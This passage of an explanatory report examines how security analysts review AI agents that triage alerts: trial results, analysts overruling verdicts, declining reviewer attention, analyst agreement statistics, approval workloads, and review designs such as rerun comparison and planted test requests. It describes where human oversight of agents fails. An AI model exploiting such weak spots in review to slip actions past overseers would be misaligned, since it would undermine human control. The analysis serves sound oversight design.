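In the same trial, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as unaided analysts. This figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and that analysts skip everything it calls harmless. With a less accurate agent and more malicious emails, the figure was 3.1 times. In both cases, about 83 percent of the gain came from having fewer emails to read. Microsoft has since renamed the agent and extended it, in preview, to some identity and cloud alerts, which the trial didn't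 cover.

Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) compared analysts with and without an investigation product from Dropzone AI. According to Dropzone AI, 148 people took part, each group worked through two simulated scenarios, and the group without the product used ordinary Amazon and Microsoft security tools. Williams's *AI tools boost speed & accuracy for security analysts in SOCs* (2025) reports that the analysts with AI were faster and more accurate. Dropzone calls the study independent, but buyers should ask who paid for it. They should also ask how analysts did when the AI was wrong, because an average over two scenarios can obscure what Bono found.

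Software can also help analysts without giving them a verdict to copy. With Dutch public funding, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025), in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, built a panel that reminds analysts what to check and runs common searches for them, without using a language model. Four trainees with the panel looked for related alerts in all 20 of their investigations of attack alerts, whereas trainees without it did so in half of theirs. The trainees with the panel also took fewer steps. The comparison is weak because the two groups were small and worked a year apart.

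### What experienced analysts overruled

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) observed how analysts in a university's SOC used an agent that investigates alerts and drafts reports. Six experienced analysts chose to use it on 108 tickets. They kept at least part of the draft on 91 percent of the tickets but kept its verdict on only 67 percent, so they weren't just approving whatever it wrote.

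Nearly all the analysts' changes made the verdict less serious. They closed 26 of the agent's 40 "uncertain" alerts as benign, including 15 from a single rule about a tunneling service that students often use. They also closed seven alerts that the agent had called malicious. The researchers judged that one of those seven was a clear mistake by the agent and the other six could be decided either way. But the published counts imply that the analysts accepted all 38 of the agent's benign verdicts. Nobody checked those verdicts independently, so they may all have been right, but they give no evidence that reviewers would catch a missed attack.

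The analysts distrusted the agent's written account of its searches until the researchers added screenshots of the pages it had consulted. They then reused at least some of the screenshots on 90 percent of tickets. Analysts can use a screenshot to confirm that a search result is real, but not that the agent searched for the right thing.

### Why a mostly right agent gets less scrutiny

If an agent's closures are right 95 percent of the time, a reviewer who spends two minutes on each one will find a mistake about every 40 minutes. At 99.9 percent, the reviewer will find one about every 33 hours. After a week without finding anything, most people would check less carefully, especially with a queue waiting.

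A more accurate agent can therefore lead to more errors after review. Suppose one agent gets 5 percent of closures wrong and its reviewers catch 80 percent of those mistakes, so 1 percent of closures are still wrong after review. A second agent gets only 2 percent wrong, but its reviewers have come to pay less attention and catch 40 percent of the mistakes, so 1.2 percent are still wrong. These figures are invented, and no study cited here has followed reviewers long enough to show how quickly their attention declines.

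SOC staff in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) shared this concern, ranking over-reliance above hallucinations (false statements a model makes up) as a risk of language models. Many still wanted to adopt the models, citing competitive pressure.

Irregular mistakes are harder to deal with than systematic ones, even when they are equally common. Suppose an agent closes 1,000 alerts a day, ten of them wrongly, and an analyst reviews a random 50 each day. The analyst will find a mistake about every second day. If all ten mistakes come from one remote-access gateway that produces 40 of the alerts, the analyst will soon notice the connection. The SOC can then send all the gateway's alerts to a person, which takes 80 minutes a day. If the mistakes have nothing in common, finding one doesn't help the analyst find the next, and catching all ten would require reviewing all 1,000 alerts.

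### How often do analysts agree with one another?

An agent that gives a different verdict on 5 percent of alerts when rerun may be at least as consistent as the people checking it. The evidence on people's consistency is limited, and none of these studies compares analysts with an agent's repeated runs on the same alerts.

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts six cases from the analysts' own SOC. The analysts made the right decision 83 percent of the time. With that accuracy, two analysts could agree on anywhere from about 70 percent of cases, if the mistakes were spread evenly over the cases, to 100 percent, if everyone got the same case wrong. Only 39 percent of the analysts' explanations identified the actual cause of the alarm, so human approval doesn't guarantee a sound reason for the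 audit file.

In the first experiment by Kersten and colleagues, five trainees investigated 200 alerts, with two trainees on each alert. The trainees gathered information in widely different orders, much as an agent's trajectories vary between runs. The paper doesn't report how often the two trainees on an alert reached the same verdict.

*SIR-Bench* (2026), a test set for incident-response agents, cites operational data suggesting that second-level analysts under time pressure typically catch 85 to 90 percent of real attacks and correctly reject 70 to 80 percent of false alarms. These figures don't measure how often analysts agree, but if two such analysts made their mistakes independently, they would agree on only 58 to 68 percent of false alarms. Real agreement is probably higher because some alarms mislead everyone.

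Raw agreement can look high simply because most alerts are harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two analysts each escalate five of 100 alerts, but only one alert is on both lists. They agree on 92 alerts, but they would agree on 90.5 percent by chance (0.95² + 0.05²), so kappa is only 0.16. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns that a low kappa in such lopsided data doesn't necessarily mean poor judgment. Still, a SOC should also report that the analysts agreed on only one of the nine alerts that either escalated.

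The same pattern appears in a related field. In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022), two reviewers agreed on 98.3 percent of the warnings from one code-scanning tool and 93.1 percent of those from another, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was low for both.

Some disagreement is legitimate. *REFINE* treats differing labels as differences in standards or context, not as errors. None of these studies showed an analyst the same alert twice, so they don't measure how consistent each analyst is. A SOC could measure this by putting old alerts back in the queue after a few months, with the names and dates changed.

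### Five hundred approvals a day

Suppose an agent sends 500 approval requests a day and each takes two minutes to review. That is 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 analyst-hours. Two minutes is realistic for a simple decision, since the analysts in Bono's trial needed about that long per email. (The paper labels its times as seconds, but nobody could triage 25 emails in 50 seconds.)

One analyst on an eight-hour shift would have only 58 seconds per request. Even with an analyst on duty around the clock, the queue would grow if half of the requests arrived during an eight-hour working day, because they would need 500 minutes of review and the analyst would have 480. An attack would make this worse by producing many requests at once, when delay does the most harm.

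Under this pressure, a one-click approval button, like the one Elastic added, makes it easy for analysts to approve the agent's verdict without checking it. The SOC can reduce the load by requiring approval only for actions that are hard to reverse or could do serious harm. With 50 such requests a day, an analyst could spend ten minutes on each and finish in just over eight hours.

### Approval, sampling and disagreements

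The table compares three ways to review the same 500 requests. In the last column, the agent runs three times on each request, and the runs disagree on an assumed 6 percent of requests.

| | Approval before action | Random sample afterwards | Review when runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cases reviewed** | 500 | 50 | 30 |
| **Analyst time** | 16.7 hours | 1.7 hours | 1 hour, plus 1,000 extra runs |
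| **Can it stop a wrong action?** | Yes | No, only reverse it | Yes, if the action waits for the other runs |
| **Most useful for** | Actions that are hard to reverse | Systematic mistakes | Irregular mistakes |
| **Main weakness** | Hurried approval | Most single mistakes escape | Mistakes the agent repeats every time |

Reviewers who only approve an agent's actions don't see the attack alerts it closes without asking. In simulated tests reported in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model closed about 90 percent of false alarms, but also 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts that showed an attack. This removed 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks the system had detected from the analysts' queue. The model removed only about 30 false alarms a day, so an analyst might have read everything it closed in little more than an hour. At that volume, letting the model close alerts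 without review saves too little time to justify the risk.

Comparing runs works well for catching irregular mistakes. If an agent wrongly closes a particular attack in one run out of five, two more runs will expose 96 percent of those closures, because the mistake is missed only if both repeat it. If the agent closes the attack in nine runs out of ten, two more runs will expose only 19 percent. If it always closes the attack, they will expose none, so the SOC also needs to review a sample of the closures on which all the runs agree.

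Disagreement between investigation methods can help an analyst choose which alerts to review. Tsegai and colleagues compared five methods on 1,247 alerts, including 225 attacks. All five caught 32 of the attacks and all five missed 26, so they disagreed on the other 167. An analyst reviewing only the disagreements would have read at most 310 alerts, more than half of them attacks. Reruns of a single agent would probably disagree less often than these different methods did. Reviewing only disagreements would also have left out the 26 attacks that all five methods missed, 23 of which AIDA, the researchers' own system, escalated.

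In any form of review, some reviewers should decide before they see the agent's verdict. Bono's results suggest that these reviewers would catch more of the attacks the agent missed but also raise more false alarms, so this method is better suited to a sample of the alerts the agent closed than to the whole queue. When runs disagree, the analyst should see the evidence from every run but not how many runs favored each decision.

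The SOC can measure how well approval works by planting requests that reviewers should reject, such as one to isolate a laptop whose name differs by two digits from the one in the alert. Software should block the planted actions even if someone approves them. If analysts approve nine of 20 such requests, approval stops only about half of these mistakes. With so few cases, the true approval rate could be anywhere from 23 to 68 percent, but even 23 percent would be too high for mistaken requests to disable an administrator's account.
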